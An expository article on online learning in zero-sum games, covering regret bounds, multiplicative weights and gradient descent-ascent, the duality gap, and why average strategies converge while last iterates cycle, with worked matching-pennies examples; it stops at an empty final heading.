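# Regret, variance and last-iterate convergence in online learning

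## What are an online learner, regret and an equilibrium?

Online learning is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies procedures which repeatedly make a decision, see the result and adjust. It has no separate training phase and does not assume that the results come from a fixed distribution. They may come from the weather, a market or an opponent who wants the procedure to fail. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is how much worse the procedure did than the best single fixed choice would have done over the same period. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1951 and thought the word "regret" too emotionally charged. The name seems to have come from John Milnor. In 1957, James Hannan gave a randomised procedure whose average regret tends to zero in a repeated game.

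When two low-regret procedures play a zero-sum game against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, but their final strategies may not. Much of the past decade's research is about why this happens and what to change.

### One learner, round by round

An online learner has d actions to choose from. In round t, three things happen.

1. The learner picks a mixed strategy xₜ, a list of d probabilities that add up to 1.
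2. The environment picks a loss vector ℓₜ, with one number between 0 and 1 for each action. It may know xₜ, but not which action the learner's random draw will produce.
3. The learner pays the expected loss ⟨ℓₜ, xₜ⟩, which is the sum of ℓₜ[i]·xₜ[i] over the actions i. It then gets some feedback about ℓₜ and computes xₜ₊₁.

The learner needs randomness to keep its regret low against an adversary. Suppose a learner with two actions had to reveal its choice in each round before the adversary set the losses. The adversary could always put loss 1 on the chosen action and loss 0 on the other. After T rounds the learner's total loss would be T, while one of the two actions, played throughout, would have had a total loss of at most T/2.

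The regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, xₜ⟩ − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ[i],

where both sums run from round 1 to round T. The first term is what the learner paid. The second is the bill for the best single action, which one can only pick out in hindsight. (Allowing the comparator to be a mixed strategy would change nothing, since a mixture never costs less than its cheapest ingredient.)

Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so that Regret(T)/T goes to zero or below. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) describes bounds that grow in proportion to T as "trivial", because with losses between 0 and 1 even a learner that always picked the worst action would have regret of at most T. The standard achievable rate is of order √T. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, recall the classical result that no learner can beat this order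 when an adversary chooses the losses. For the multiplicative-weights method described below, Orabona proves an upper bound of √(2T ln d). With two actions, this is about 11.8 after 100 rounds and about 118 after 10,000, so the bound on regret per round falls tenfold, from 0.118 to 0.0118, when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

A learner can have zero regret without choosing the best action in every round. Suppose the loss vectors alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). A learner that plays each action with probability ½ has an expected loss of ½ per round. Over any even number of rounds, each fixed action has the same average loss, so the learner's regret is zero, although choosing the better action in every round would have given zero loss.

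### Two update rules and the families behind them

*Follow-the-leader*, the obvious rule of playing whichever action has the lowest total loss so far, can suffer linear regret when losses are linear, as they are here (Mertikopoulos, 2021, *Online Learning in Games*). Suppose there are two actions and the first loss vector is (0.5, 0). Action 2 now leads, so the environment plays (0, 1). The totals become (0.5, 1), action 1 leads, and the environment plays (1, 0). If the environment keeps alternating, the learner loses 1 every round from round 2 onwards, about twice the average loss of either fixed action. This happens because the learner switches completely from one action to the other, and shifting probability gradually avoids it.

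The *multiplicative weights update* (MWU) does this by shrinking each probability according to the loss of its action and then rescaling:

xₜ₊₁[i] = xₜ[i]·exp(−η ℓₜ[i]) / Σⱼ xₜ[j]·exp(−η ℓₜ[j]).

The step size η sets how strongly the learner reacts to losses. Suppose xₜ = (0.5, 0.5), the loss vector is (0.8, 0.2) and η = 0.5. The first weight becomes 0.5·exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.335 and the second 0.5·exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.452. Dividing both by their sum, 0.788, gives xₜ₊₁ ≈ (0.426, 0.574). The old strategy has a loss of 0.5 and the new one has a loss of 0.455 against the same loss vector.

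Gradient descent works by subtraction instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η ℓₜ),

where Π returns the nearest point that is a proper probability vector. The loss vector is the gradient here, because the expected loss is linear in xₜ. With the same numbers, (0.5, 0.5) − 0.5·(0.8, 0.2) = (0.1, 0.4), and the nearest probability vector is (0.35, 0.65). When two players of a zero-sum game both use the rule, one steps down the slope of the shared payoff and the other steps up it, hence *gradient descent-ascent* (GDA).

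Each rule belongs to a larger family. *Follow-the-regularised-leader* (FTRL) looks at the whole sum of past losses, Lₜ = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₜ, and adds a penalty R that discourages extreme strategies:

xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimises ⟨Lₜ, x⟩ + R(x)/η.

*Mirror descent* looks only at the latest loss and charges for moving away from the current point:

xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimises η⟨ℓₜ, x⟩ + D(x, xₜ).

Here D is the Bregman divergence, a kind of distance built from R and defined by D(x, x′) = R(x) − R(x′) − ⟨∇R(x′), x − x′⟩. If R is half the squared length of x, then D is half the ordinary squared distance, and mirror descent becomes the gradient step above. If R is the negative entropy Σᵢ x[i] ln x[i], both families produce the MWU iterates.

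With the squared-length penalty, mirror descent and FTRL behave differently because they store different information. Let two actions start level, with η = 0.5, and let the loss vector be (1, 0) for ten rounds and (0, 1) from then on. The gradient step drives the first action's probability to 0 in two rounds and keeps it there until the losses flip, then needs two rounds to bring it back to ½. FTRL with the same penalty also reaches 0, but by the flip its running total has action 1 ten units behind, so it needs ten rounds of the new losses to return to ½. MWU needs ten as well. Its probabilities never reach exactly zero (after the first ten rounds the first one is about 0.007), so the current point still encodes the entire history. Orabona describes the contrast in terms of memory, since on a bounded set mirror descent keeps only the last point, while FTRL keeps the full record. This difference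 hardly affects the regret guarantees, but it matters a great deal for the last iterate, and Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) put their conclusion in the title *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*.

An *optimistic* update adds a guess at the next loss vector. The guess is usually the latest loss vector, which therefore counts twice. For example, optimistic MWU (OMWU) sets xₜ₊₁[i] proportional to exp(−η(Lₜ[i] + ℓₜ[i])). Optimistic GDA is called OGDA. Good guesses lower the regret, and it is still of order √T if the guesses are bad.

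### Zero-sum games and the duality gap

A two-player zero-sum matrix game consists of a table A of numbers, here between 0 and 1. The row player picks a row i, the column player picks a column j, and the entry A[i, j] is the row player's loss and the column player's gain. If they play mixed strategies x and y, the expected loss is xᵀAy, which the row player tries to minimize and the column player tries to maximize.

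The running example is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player loses 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise.

| Row player's loss | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Row shows tails | 0 | 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair (x\*, y\*) from which neither player gains by changing alone. Every game of this kind has at least one, possibly in mixed strategies, and all its equilibria give the same expected loss, the *value* of the game. The value is what the row player can hold the loss down to against the best opposing play, and also what the column player can force it up to:

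v = minₓ maxᵧ xᵀAy = maxᵧ minₓ xᵀAy.

In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players toss a fair coin, and the value of the game is v = ½. The row player then loses ½ on average whatever the column player does, even if the row player announces this plan in advance.

A game can have more than one equilibrium. In Orabona's example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The cutter's only equilibrium strategy is to cut evenly, but the chooser may take the larger piece with any probability from ½ to 1. Convergence "to equilibrium" therefore means getting close to a set of equilibria, and the measure of closeness must not depend on which of them is nearest.

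The payoff itself is no good for this. If the row player tosses a fair coin and the column player always shows heads, the expected loss is ½, exactly the value, and yet the row player could cut it to 0 by always showing tails. The *duality gap* catches this, because it adds up what each player could gain by changing alone:

gap(x, y) = maxᵧ′ xᵀAy′ − minₓ′ x′ᵀAy.

The gap is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If the gap is at most ε, the pair is an *ε-equilibrium*, meaning neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Conversely, an ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε.

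In matching pennies the formula collapses to something one can do in the head. Let the row player show heads with probability p and the column player with probability q. The column player's best reply earns the larger of p and 1 − p, and the row player's best reply costs the smaller of q and 1 − q, so

gap = |p − ½| + |q − ½|.

At the uniform pair, p = q = ½ and the gap is 0. At any pure pair the gap is ½ + ½ = 1, the largest possible when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it comes entirely from one player. If both coins show heads, the row player loses 1 and could lose nothing by switching to tails. If the coins differ, the column player could gain 1 by switching.

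The MWU step worked out earlier is a move in this game, because its loss vector (0.8, 0.2) is what the row player faces when the column player shows heads with probability 0.8. The row player started at p = 0.5, so the gap was 0.3, all of it due to the column player's bias. The step to p ≈ 0.426 cut the row player's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.455, but it moved the players further from equilibrium. The gap rose to 0.374 because the row player was now biased too.

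When both players are online learners, each one serves as the other's environment. The row player's loss vector in round t is Ayₜ and the column player's is −Aᵀxₜ, and GDA reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η Ayₜ), yₜ₊₁ = Π(yₜ + η Aᵀxₜ).

To run either update, a player needs to see only the losses of their own actions, and doesn't need to know the table A or the other player's strategy. Learning this way, without communication, is called *uncoupled*.

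### What the learner gets to see

Mertikopoulos ranks the kinds of feedback from best to worst: the whole loss function, its exact gradient, the gradient plus noise, and only the loss paid. In matrix games the first two are the same, because the loss vector is the gradient. Under *full feedback*, the learner sees the expected loss of every action. Under *bandit feedback*, it sees only the realised loss of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler learns nothing about the levers they don't pull.

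Suppose the row player in matching pennies faces an opponent who shows heads with probability 0.8. Under full feedback, the row player sees the expected payoffs of heads and tails, (0.8, 0.2). Under bandit feedback, the row player picks a side at random, say heads, and sees only that side's payoff for the round, which is 1 or 0. The average payoff for heads would approach 0.8 over many rounds, but a single payoff is a poor estimate and gives no direct information about tails. The random variation in these payoffs is *feedback noise*, one of several unrelated quantities that papers call variance. Full feedback is more artificial, since a real opponent shows a coin and not a probability, but most of the cleanest theorems assume it.

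### Average, random, best and last

T rounds produce T pairs of strategies, called *iterates*, and there are at least four ways to judge them. The *average iterate* is the pair (x̄, ȳ) of mean strategies. The *random iterate* is a pair drawn at random from the rounds, and its expected gap is the mean of the T gaps. The *best iterate* is the pair with the smallest gap so far. The *last iterate* is the most recent pair. Here is an invented run of six rounds of matching pennies.

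| Round | Row: chance of heads | Column: chance of heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both columns of probabilities average exactly 0.5, so the average iterate is the equilibrium and its gap is 0. The best iterate is round 3, with a gap of 0.1. The random iterate has an expected gap of about 0.47, and the last iterate has a gap of 0.6. Looking only at the average would suggest perfect success, even though the players are further from equilibrium in round 6 than they were at the start.

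*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) orders three of the four by strength. A last-iterate bound that holds at every round also bounds the mean of the gaps (random-iterate), which is never smaller than the smallest gap (best-iterate). A random-iterate bound also covers the average iterate, because the gap is a convex function and so the gap of the mean strategies is at most the mean of the gaps. The reverse does not follow, as the table shows.

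Whether the best, average or last iterate matters depends on the setting. A programmer who runs both players on one machine to solve a game can compute the gap each round and keep the best pair, or return the average at the end. An uncoupled player can do neither for the pair. The row player sees Ayₜ but not xₜᵀA, which the gap also requires, so it can't tell which round had the smallest gap. For players who bear the consequences of what they play, the last iterate matters.

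*Last-iterate convergence* therefore means that the gap of the pair played in round t goes to zero as t grows, with a bound that holds at every round. The bound must hold at every round because a guarantee for a single round T, announced in advance, is easy to get, as Cai and colleagues point out in their paper on turning average iterates into last ones. Each player can run any low-regret learner for T − 1 rounds and then play the average of its strategies in round T. That last pair is close to equilibrium, but the T − 1 pairs before it can be far from it.

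## What does low regret prove about a game?

A short calculation shows why the average strategies of two low-regret learners approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game, and why their strategies in any single round need not be close to it.

### The average-iterate theorem

Suppose the players have used the pairs (xₜ, yₜ) for T rounds, with averages x̄ and ȳ.

1. By definition, the row player's regret is Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − minₓ Σₜ xᵀAyₜ.
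2. In the second term x stays the same in every round, and the payoff is linear in the column player's strategy. So Σₜ xᵀAyₜ equals T·xᵀAȳ, and the row player's regret is Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − T·minₓ xᵀAȳ.
3. The column player wants the payoff to be high, so the same steps with the signs reversed give a regret of T·maxᵧ x̄ᵀAy − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ.
4. Add the two regrets. The total payoff Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ cancels, because the row player pays exactly what the column player receives. This leaves T·(maxᵧ x̄ᵀAy − minₓ xᵀAȳ), which is T times the duality gap of the average pair.

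Dividing by T gives the theorem:

gap(x̄, ȳ) = (row player's regret + column player's regret) / T.

The total payoff is the only term that depends on how the two players' strategies were paired in each round. Once it cancels, the remaining terms depend only on each player's average strategy.

The usual citation for this result is *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Many papers state the result as an upper bound, but Cai and colleagues prove it as an equality in their paper on turning average iterates into last iterates.

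The invented six-round run of matching pennies from the previous section can serve as a check. The row player's expected losses total 3.24, and either fixed action would have lost 3, so the row player's regret is 0.24. The column player gained 3.24, and a fixed action would have gained 3, so the column player's regret is −0.24. The two regrets sum to zero, which equals the gap of the average pair.

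As that example shows, the theorem is about the sum of the regrets. If both players alternated heads and tails in lockstep, the average pair would be the equilibrium, but the row player would lose every round and have a regret of T/2, while the column player's regret would be −T/2. Concluding that both players did well requires a separate bound on each regret, which low-regret learners provide.

### Putting numbers in

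For MWU the bound takes a few lines. Give each action i the weight exp(−η Lₜ[i]), where Lₜ[i] is its total loss so far, and let Wₜ be the sum of the d weights, so that W₀ = d. In round t this sum shrinks by the factor Σᵢ xₜ[i]·exp(−η ℓₜ[i]). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities confined to an interval, caps the factor at exp(−η⟨ℓₜ, xₜ⟩ + η²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds the sum of weights is therefore at most d·exp(−η·(learner's total loss) + η²T/8). It is also at least exp(−η·(best action's total loss)), because the best action's weight is one of the d terms. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

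Regret(T) ≤ (ln d)/η + ηT/8.

The step size η = √(8 ln d / T) makes the right-hand side smallest, and the bound becomes √(T ln d / 2).

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107. The same bound applies to the column player, whose losses lie between −1 and 0, because adding 1 to every loss changes neither the strategies nor the regret. The average pair therefore has a gap of at most 2·107/10,000, or about 0.021.

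The constant here is half the one in the bound quoted earlier from Orabona's book. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) also has a larger constant, which would give a regret of about 217 and a gap of about 0.043. All three bounds are correct and shrink as 1/√T.

Reaching a gap of at most ε takes about 2 ln d / ε² rounds, where d is the number of actions per player. For ε = 0.01, that is about 46,000 rounds with 10 actions and 276,000 with a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of actions, but it quadruples each time the gap is halved.

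### A proof of the minmax theorem

The previous section assumed that minₓ maxᵧ xᵀAy and maxᵧ minₓ xᵀAy are equal. This is von Neumann's minmax theorem, and it follows from the existence of low-regret learners. The first number is never smaller than the second, and the gap of any pair is at least the difference between them. Two low-regret learners bring the gap of their average pair below any positive number, so the difference must be zero.

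Freund and Schapire's 1996 version needs only one learner. The column player sees xₜ in each round and picks a best reply to it, so the column player's regret can't be positive. The gap of the average pair is therefore at most the row player's regret divided by T, which is 0.011 with the numbers above. A best reply can always be a single column, so the column player's average strategy needs to mix at most T columns, however many the table has. Freund and Schapire had in mind games whose table is unknown or too large to solve by linear programming.

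### One learner: online-to-batch conversion

The theorem has a counterpart for a single learner with no opponent. Suppose the loss functions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, for example by choosing training examples at random, and let f(x) be the expected loss of the choice x. The aim is to find an x with low f(x). *Online-to-batch conversion* runs a low-regret learner through the examples once and returns the average of its choices. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) gives the following short proof for convex losses.

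- The learner picks xₜ before seeing the loss function of round t, so its expected loss in that round is the expected value of f(xₜ).
- Any fixed alternative u has an expected total loss of T·f(u). The mean of the f(xₜ) is therefore, in expectation, at most f(u) plus the regret divided by T.
- Because f is convex, f(x̄) is at most the mean of the f(xₜ).

The expected value of f(x̄) is at most f(u) + Regret(T)/T. For MWU with 10 actions and 10,000 examples, the average mixture is within about 0.011 of the best action in expectation. *Fast Minimization of Expected Logarithmic Loss via Stochastic Dual Averaging* (2023) credits the conversion to Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. It states the conversion for a learner that sees only noisy gradients of f, and its bound holds for the running average at every round. Orabona also proves a version that holds with high probability rather than only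 in expectation.

According to *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025), online-to-batch conversion is enough to reach the best possible rate of 1/√T for convex functions with bounded slope, and 1/T for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) changes the conversion by measuring each gradient at the running average instead of the learner's latest choice. The average is then the point used in every round, and the guarantee stays almost the same.

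Both theorems apply to a game where the column player has only one action. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* that the duality gap in such a game equals the row player's excess loss over the best action.

With one learner and a fixed f, the proof bounds the mean of the f(xₜ) before it uses the average choice, so low regret guarantees that a randomly chosen round is likely to be good too. If the mean excess loss is 0.011, for example, at most 11% of the rounds can have an excess of 0.1 or more. This guarantee does not carry over to games, because the opponent's choices can change the learner's loss function from round to round.

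### A cycle with no regret and no good rounds

Suppose the row player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, while the column player repeats heads, tails, tails, heads. The row player loses 1 when the coins match.

| Round | Row | Column | Row's loss | Row's regret so far | Column's regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
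| 3 | Tails | Tails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After every four rounds, both regrets are zero and the average pair is the equilibrium. In between, the two regrets never add up to more than 1, so the gap of the average pair is at most 1/T, far better than the bound for MWU. Yet both players use a pure strategy in every round, so the best, random and last iterates all have a gap of 1, the largest possible. Each of the four possible outcomes comes up once per cycle, so even their frequencies match those expected from two fair coins.

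The script these players follow can be built into a low-regret learner, which answers the objection that they have learned nothing. Each player follows the script while their own regret is at most 1, and switches permanently to MWU if it ever exceeds 1. Against any opponent, following the script first adds at most 2 to MWU's regret. Cai and colleagues suggest the same kind of switch to protect their own method from hostile opponents. When two of these learners play each other, neither one's regret ever exceeds 1, so they repeat the cycle forever.

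Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a similar example from a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors. Two players who always play the best reply to each other's last move cycle through the same six action pairs forever. Hartline also proves, more generally, that a run of play has no regret exactly when the frequencies of the action pairs form a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player would have gained by committing to one fixed action beforehand. Frequencies don't depend on order, so shuffling the rounds of any finished run to put the worst pair last would leave both players' regrets and averages unchanged.

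Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, distinguish the players' time-averages from their day-to-day behaviour, and give markets and teams of robots as cases where the day-to-day behaviour matters. The four-round cycle proves only that low-regret play can cycle. The next section examines whether standard learners do.

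*Dynamic regret* tracks individual rounds by comparing the learner with the best reply to each one. In round t the row player falls short of the best reply by xₜᵀAyₜ − minₓ xᵀAyₜ, and the column player by maxᵧ xₜᵀAy − xₜᵀAyₜ. When these are added, the payoff xₜᵀAyₜ cancels within the round, leaving gap(xₜ, yₜ). The players' total dynamic regret is the sum of these gaps over all rounds.

In the cycle, dynamic regret grows by 4 every four rounds, while ordinary regret returns to zero. Ordinary regret can't bound dynamic regret because it compares the player only with a fixed action, which is an easy benchmark when the opponent keeps changing.

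### Bad rounds that never stop

Two players can follow low-regret learners in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In those rounds both players show heads, whatever their learners recommend, and the learners ignore the result.

The first 10,000 rounds contain 14 such rounds, the last being round 8,192. Each can raise a player's regret by at most 1, so the sum of the two regrets rises by at most 28, and the bound on the average pair's gap by at most 0.0028. The actual increase is at most half of that, because the two regrets from a single round add up to its gap, which can't exceed 1. For the MWU learners above, the bound goes from about 0.021 to 0.024. A million rounds contain only 20 bad ones, but bad rounds keep occurring indefinitely, and the gap is 1 in each.

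If the players toss fair coins in all the other rounds, then after 10,000 rounds each player's average strategy shows heads with probability 0.5007, and the average pair has a gap of 0.0014. The mean of the per-round gaps is also 0.0014, so a random iterate has a small expected gap too, and total dynamic regret is just 14. Only a bound on every round would rule out the bad rounds. An average over T rounds can't rule out failure on a share of them that shrinks to zero, because the effect of those rounds on the average vanishes as T grows.

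In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) published a construction of this kind for reinforcement learning, where a learner faces an unknown environment in repeated episodes. For any regret allowance that grows without limit, however slowly, the learner plays optimally except for one mistake each time the allowance has grown enough to permit it. With an allowance of log₂ T and mistakes that each add 1 to regret, the mistakes fall on rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. They worried that a medical treatment policy with the best possible regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment, since a few severe failures and many mild ones can produce the same regret.

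The usual regret bound, of order √T, is much looser than a logarithmic one. It allows a number of worst-possible rounds that grows like √T, and they can fall anywhere, including at the end. However, if the shortfall in every round t is at most of order 1/√t, the shortfalls do add up to regret of order √T. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, define a guarantee of this form, which must hold for all rounds at once with high probability, and show that it implies near-optimal regret but is not implied by it.

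Some well-known algorithms have recurring bad rounds. Upper-confidence-bound methods for bandit problems choose the action whose payoff could plausibly be the highest, so they occasionally return to an action they have rarely tried. Hait and colleagues describe a conflict between low regret, which requires good play in most rounds, and last-iterate convergence, which requires it in all of them. Liu and colleagues proved that one such method, lil'UCB, can't meet their every-round guarantee at a near-optimal rate.

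Under bandit feedback, no learner can give up the worse action entirely and still guarantee sublinear expected regret. Dann and colleagues prove this with two slot machines that pay out with probability ½ + ε and ½. Suppose a learner sometimes stops trying the second machine after finitely many pulls. If that machine's true probability were ½ + 2ε, the learner would, with positive probability, see the same results and stop in the same way, and its regret would then grow in proportion to T. To keep expected regret sublinear in both cases, the learner must keep pulling the worse machine forever. Its mixed strategy can still converge, as long as the probability of that pull shrinks to zero.

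## Why do standard low-regret learners circle instead of settling?

GDA and MWU circle in matching pennies even though, unlike the players in the four-round cycle, they don't follow a preset sequence of moves. The reason is easiest to see in a game without probabilities.

### Gradient steps on f(x, y) = xy

One player chooses a number x and wants xy to be small. The other chooses a number y and wants xy to be large. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), because a player whose opponent has chosen anything but 0 can always gain by moving further. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so GDA reads

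xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η yₜ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η xₜ.

Square both equations and add them. The cross terms −2ηxₜyₜ and +2ηxₜyₜ cancel, which leaves

xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

Every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η², so no choice of η makes the distance shrink. The step (−ηyₜ, ηxₜ) is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current pair, so it follows a tangent to the circle around the equilibrium and ends outside that circle.

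With η = 0.1, the squared distance doubles in about 70 rounds, a little more than the 63 rounds of a full lap. A smaller step slows the spiral without reversing it. If η = 1/√T, the squared distance grows over T rounds by a factor of (1 + 1/T)ᵀ, which is about 2.7 for large T. With T = 10,000, the pair makes about 16 laps and ends 1.65 times as far out as it began. If the step size instead shrinks as 1/√t, the squared distance grows by a factor of exactly T + 1, the product of the per-round factors 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on.

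Matching pennies is the same game inside a box. Let a = p − ½ and b = q − ½ be the players' leanings towards heads. The row player's expected loss is ½ + 2ab, and a GDA step changes a by −ηb and b by +ηa. Until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, the players follow exactly the spiral above. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 with η = 0.1, they are at distance ½ from equilibrium after about 324 rounds, or five laps, and the gap has risen from 0.1 to at least 0.5. (Optimistic and extra-gradient variants of GDA do converge, as Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*.)

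### Continuous time: the distance stays the same

With infinitely small and frequent steps, GDA on xy moves in a circle around the equilibrium. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves the equivalent for every FTRL learner in a zero-sum game with an *interior* equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action of both players positive probability.

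For MWU, the distance in question is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(x\*‖x) = Σᵢ x\*[i] ln(x\*[i]/x[i]).

The row player's divergence from equilibrium is zero when x = x\* and grows without limit as the probability x gives to any action used in x\* goes to zero. It changes at the rate x\*ᵀAy − xᵀAy, and the column player's changes at the rate xᵀAy − xᵀAy\*. The current payoff xᵀAy cancels in the sum, leaving x\*ᵀAy − xᵀAy\*. If both players use all their actions in equilibrium, each must be indifferent between them, so every column strategy earns v, the value of the game, against x\*, and every row strategy loses v against y\*. Both terms therefore equal v, and the total divergence is constant. One player can approach equilibrium only as fast as the other moves away.

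In matching pennies this means that p(1−p)·q(1−q) never changes. If the players start at p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, their strategies follow a closed curve forever, and the column player's chance of heads, q, swings between 0.8 and 0.2.

With more actions the path need not close, but play still returns near its start. Mertikopoulos and colleagues follow a set of starting points in the space of the players' cumulative payoffs. Each player's payoffs change at a rate that depends only on the other player's strategy, so the set can change shape but not volume. Because total distance from equilibrium stays constant, the set also remains in a bounded region once payoffs are measured relative to one fixed action. If it never returned to where it had been, it would have to keep covering new volume forever, which is impossible in a bounded region. Almost every path therefore returns arbitrarily close to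 its starting point, infinitely often. Henri Poincaré used this argument in 1890 in his work on the motion of three bodies under gravity. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) develops the comparison with physics, with total distance from equilibrium in the role of energy.

If the game has no interior equilibrium, the distance falls while the players abandon actions that no equilibrium uses, and then they circle among the remaining actions. For example, if the row player in matching pennies had a third action that always lost 1, its probability would fall to zero and the players would cycle as they do in the original game. Play converges only if the game's single equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies.

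### Discrete MWU: the distance grows

Real learners take steps of finite size. Two works from 2018 showed independently what this does to MWU: Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. The key step takes a few lines. From the update rule, the row player's divergence changes in round t by

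KL(x\*‖xₜ₊₁) − KL(x\*‖xₜ) = η⟨ℓₜ, x\*⟩ + ln Σⱼ xₜ[j]·exp(−ηℓₜ[j]).

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm equals −η⟨ℓₜ, xₜ⟩ plus some excess eₜ ≥ 0. For small η, eₜ is close to η²/2 times the *loss variance*, the variance of the loss of an action drawn from xₜ. The row player's divergence changes by η(x\*ᵀAyₜ − xₜᵀAyₜ) + eₜ, and the column player's by η(xₜᵀAyₜ − xₜᵀAy\*) + e′ₜ, where e′ₜ is the column player's excess. The bracketed terms cancel as they did in continuous time, so the sum of the two divergences rises by eₜ + e′ₜ.

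In the MWU step worked out in the first section, for example, the row player moved from p = 0.5 to about 0.426 while the column player stayed at q = 0.8. The loss variance was 0.09 and η was 0.5, so the divergence should rise by about 0.011, and it does rise from 0.223 to 0.234.

With a constant step size, these small rises drive play to the boundary. If the total divergence stayed below some bound, play would remain in a region away from both the boundary and the equilibria. The loss variance has a positive minimum there, so the divergence would rise by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually exceed the bound. The divergence therefore grows without limit, and for any threshold, there is a round after which at least one player always has an action with probability below it. In matching pennies, this means that in every round from some point on, at least one player chooses one side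 with probability close to 1, and the gap stays above 0.49.

The players do not settle at the boundary either. For small constant steps in games whose only equilibrium is interior, Cheung proved that at least two of the probabilities fall arbitrarily close to zero and then recover above a fixed level infinitely often.

Tuning the step size to the number of rounds T limits the drift away from equilibrium. By Hoeffding's lemma, eₜ is at most η²/8, so with η = √(8 ln d / T) the KL divergence rises by at most 2 ln d over the run, or about 1.39 in matching pennies. But the divergence never falls, so by this measure the last pair of strategies is no closer to equilibrium than the first. Bailey and Piliouras showed that the outward drift also occurs with decreasing step sizes, other FTRL learners and networks of more than two players.

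Two players who start exactly at equilibrium stay there if they see each other's mixed strategies. If they see only sampled actions, MWU moves them away from it, as Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*.

### Nearby starting points separate

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, applied the volume argument to MWU with finite steps. In matching pennies the calculation fits in two dimensions. Describe the players by their log-odds of heads, u = ln(p/(1−p)) and w = ln(q/(1−q)). A round of MWU changes u by −η(2q−1) and w by +η(2p−1), and it multiplies the area of a tiny patch of starting points by

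1 + 4η²·p(1−p)·q(1−q).

Near equilibrium with η = 0.1, the patch doubles in area about every 278 rounds. For a general payoff table, the area grows each round by a factor of 1 + Cη², plus terms of order η⁴. Here C is the variance of what remains of a randomly drawn payoff entry after subtracting the averages for its row and column. C can't be negative because it is a variance, and it is zero only in games where each player has an action that is best whatever the other does.

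If volume grows exponentially, some distances between points must too. Cheung and Piliouras conclude that the *Lyapunov time*, the time two nearby starting points take to double their separation, is at most of order 1/η². They call MWU chaotic in this sense and argue that its day-to-day play cannot be meaningfully predicted.

That conclusion seems stronger than the theorem supports. GDA on xy passes the same test, because the distance between trajectories from any two starting points doubles in about 139 rounds when η = 0.1, but a one-line formula gives every later position. The theorem also covers only the rounds in which all probabilities stay above a fixed level, and the factor above approaches 1 as play nears the boundary. The theorem does establish that small differences in the players' early payoffs become large ones.

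The volume argument gives another proof that play leaves the interior. The cumulative payoffs can change only by a bounded amount per round, so the volume of any cloud grows at most like a power of t. Exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit, so some starting points in every cloud must leave the region where the growth occurs. Cheung and Piliouras extend this to step sizes that shrink like c/√t for a large enough constant c, which is the usual schedule for keeping regret low. This version is weaker than the drift result in one respect, because it covers only a dense set of starting points.

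### Why the regret stays low

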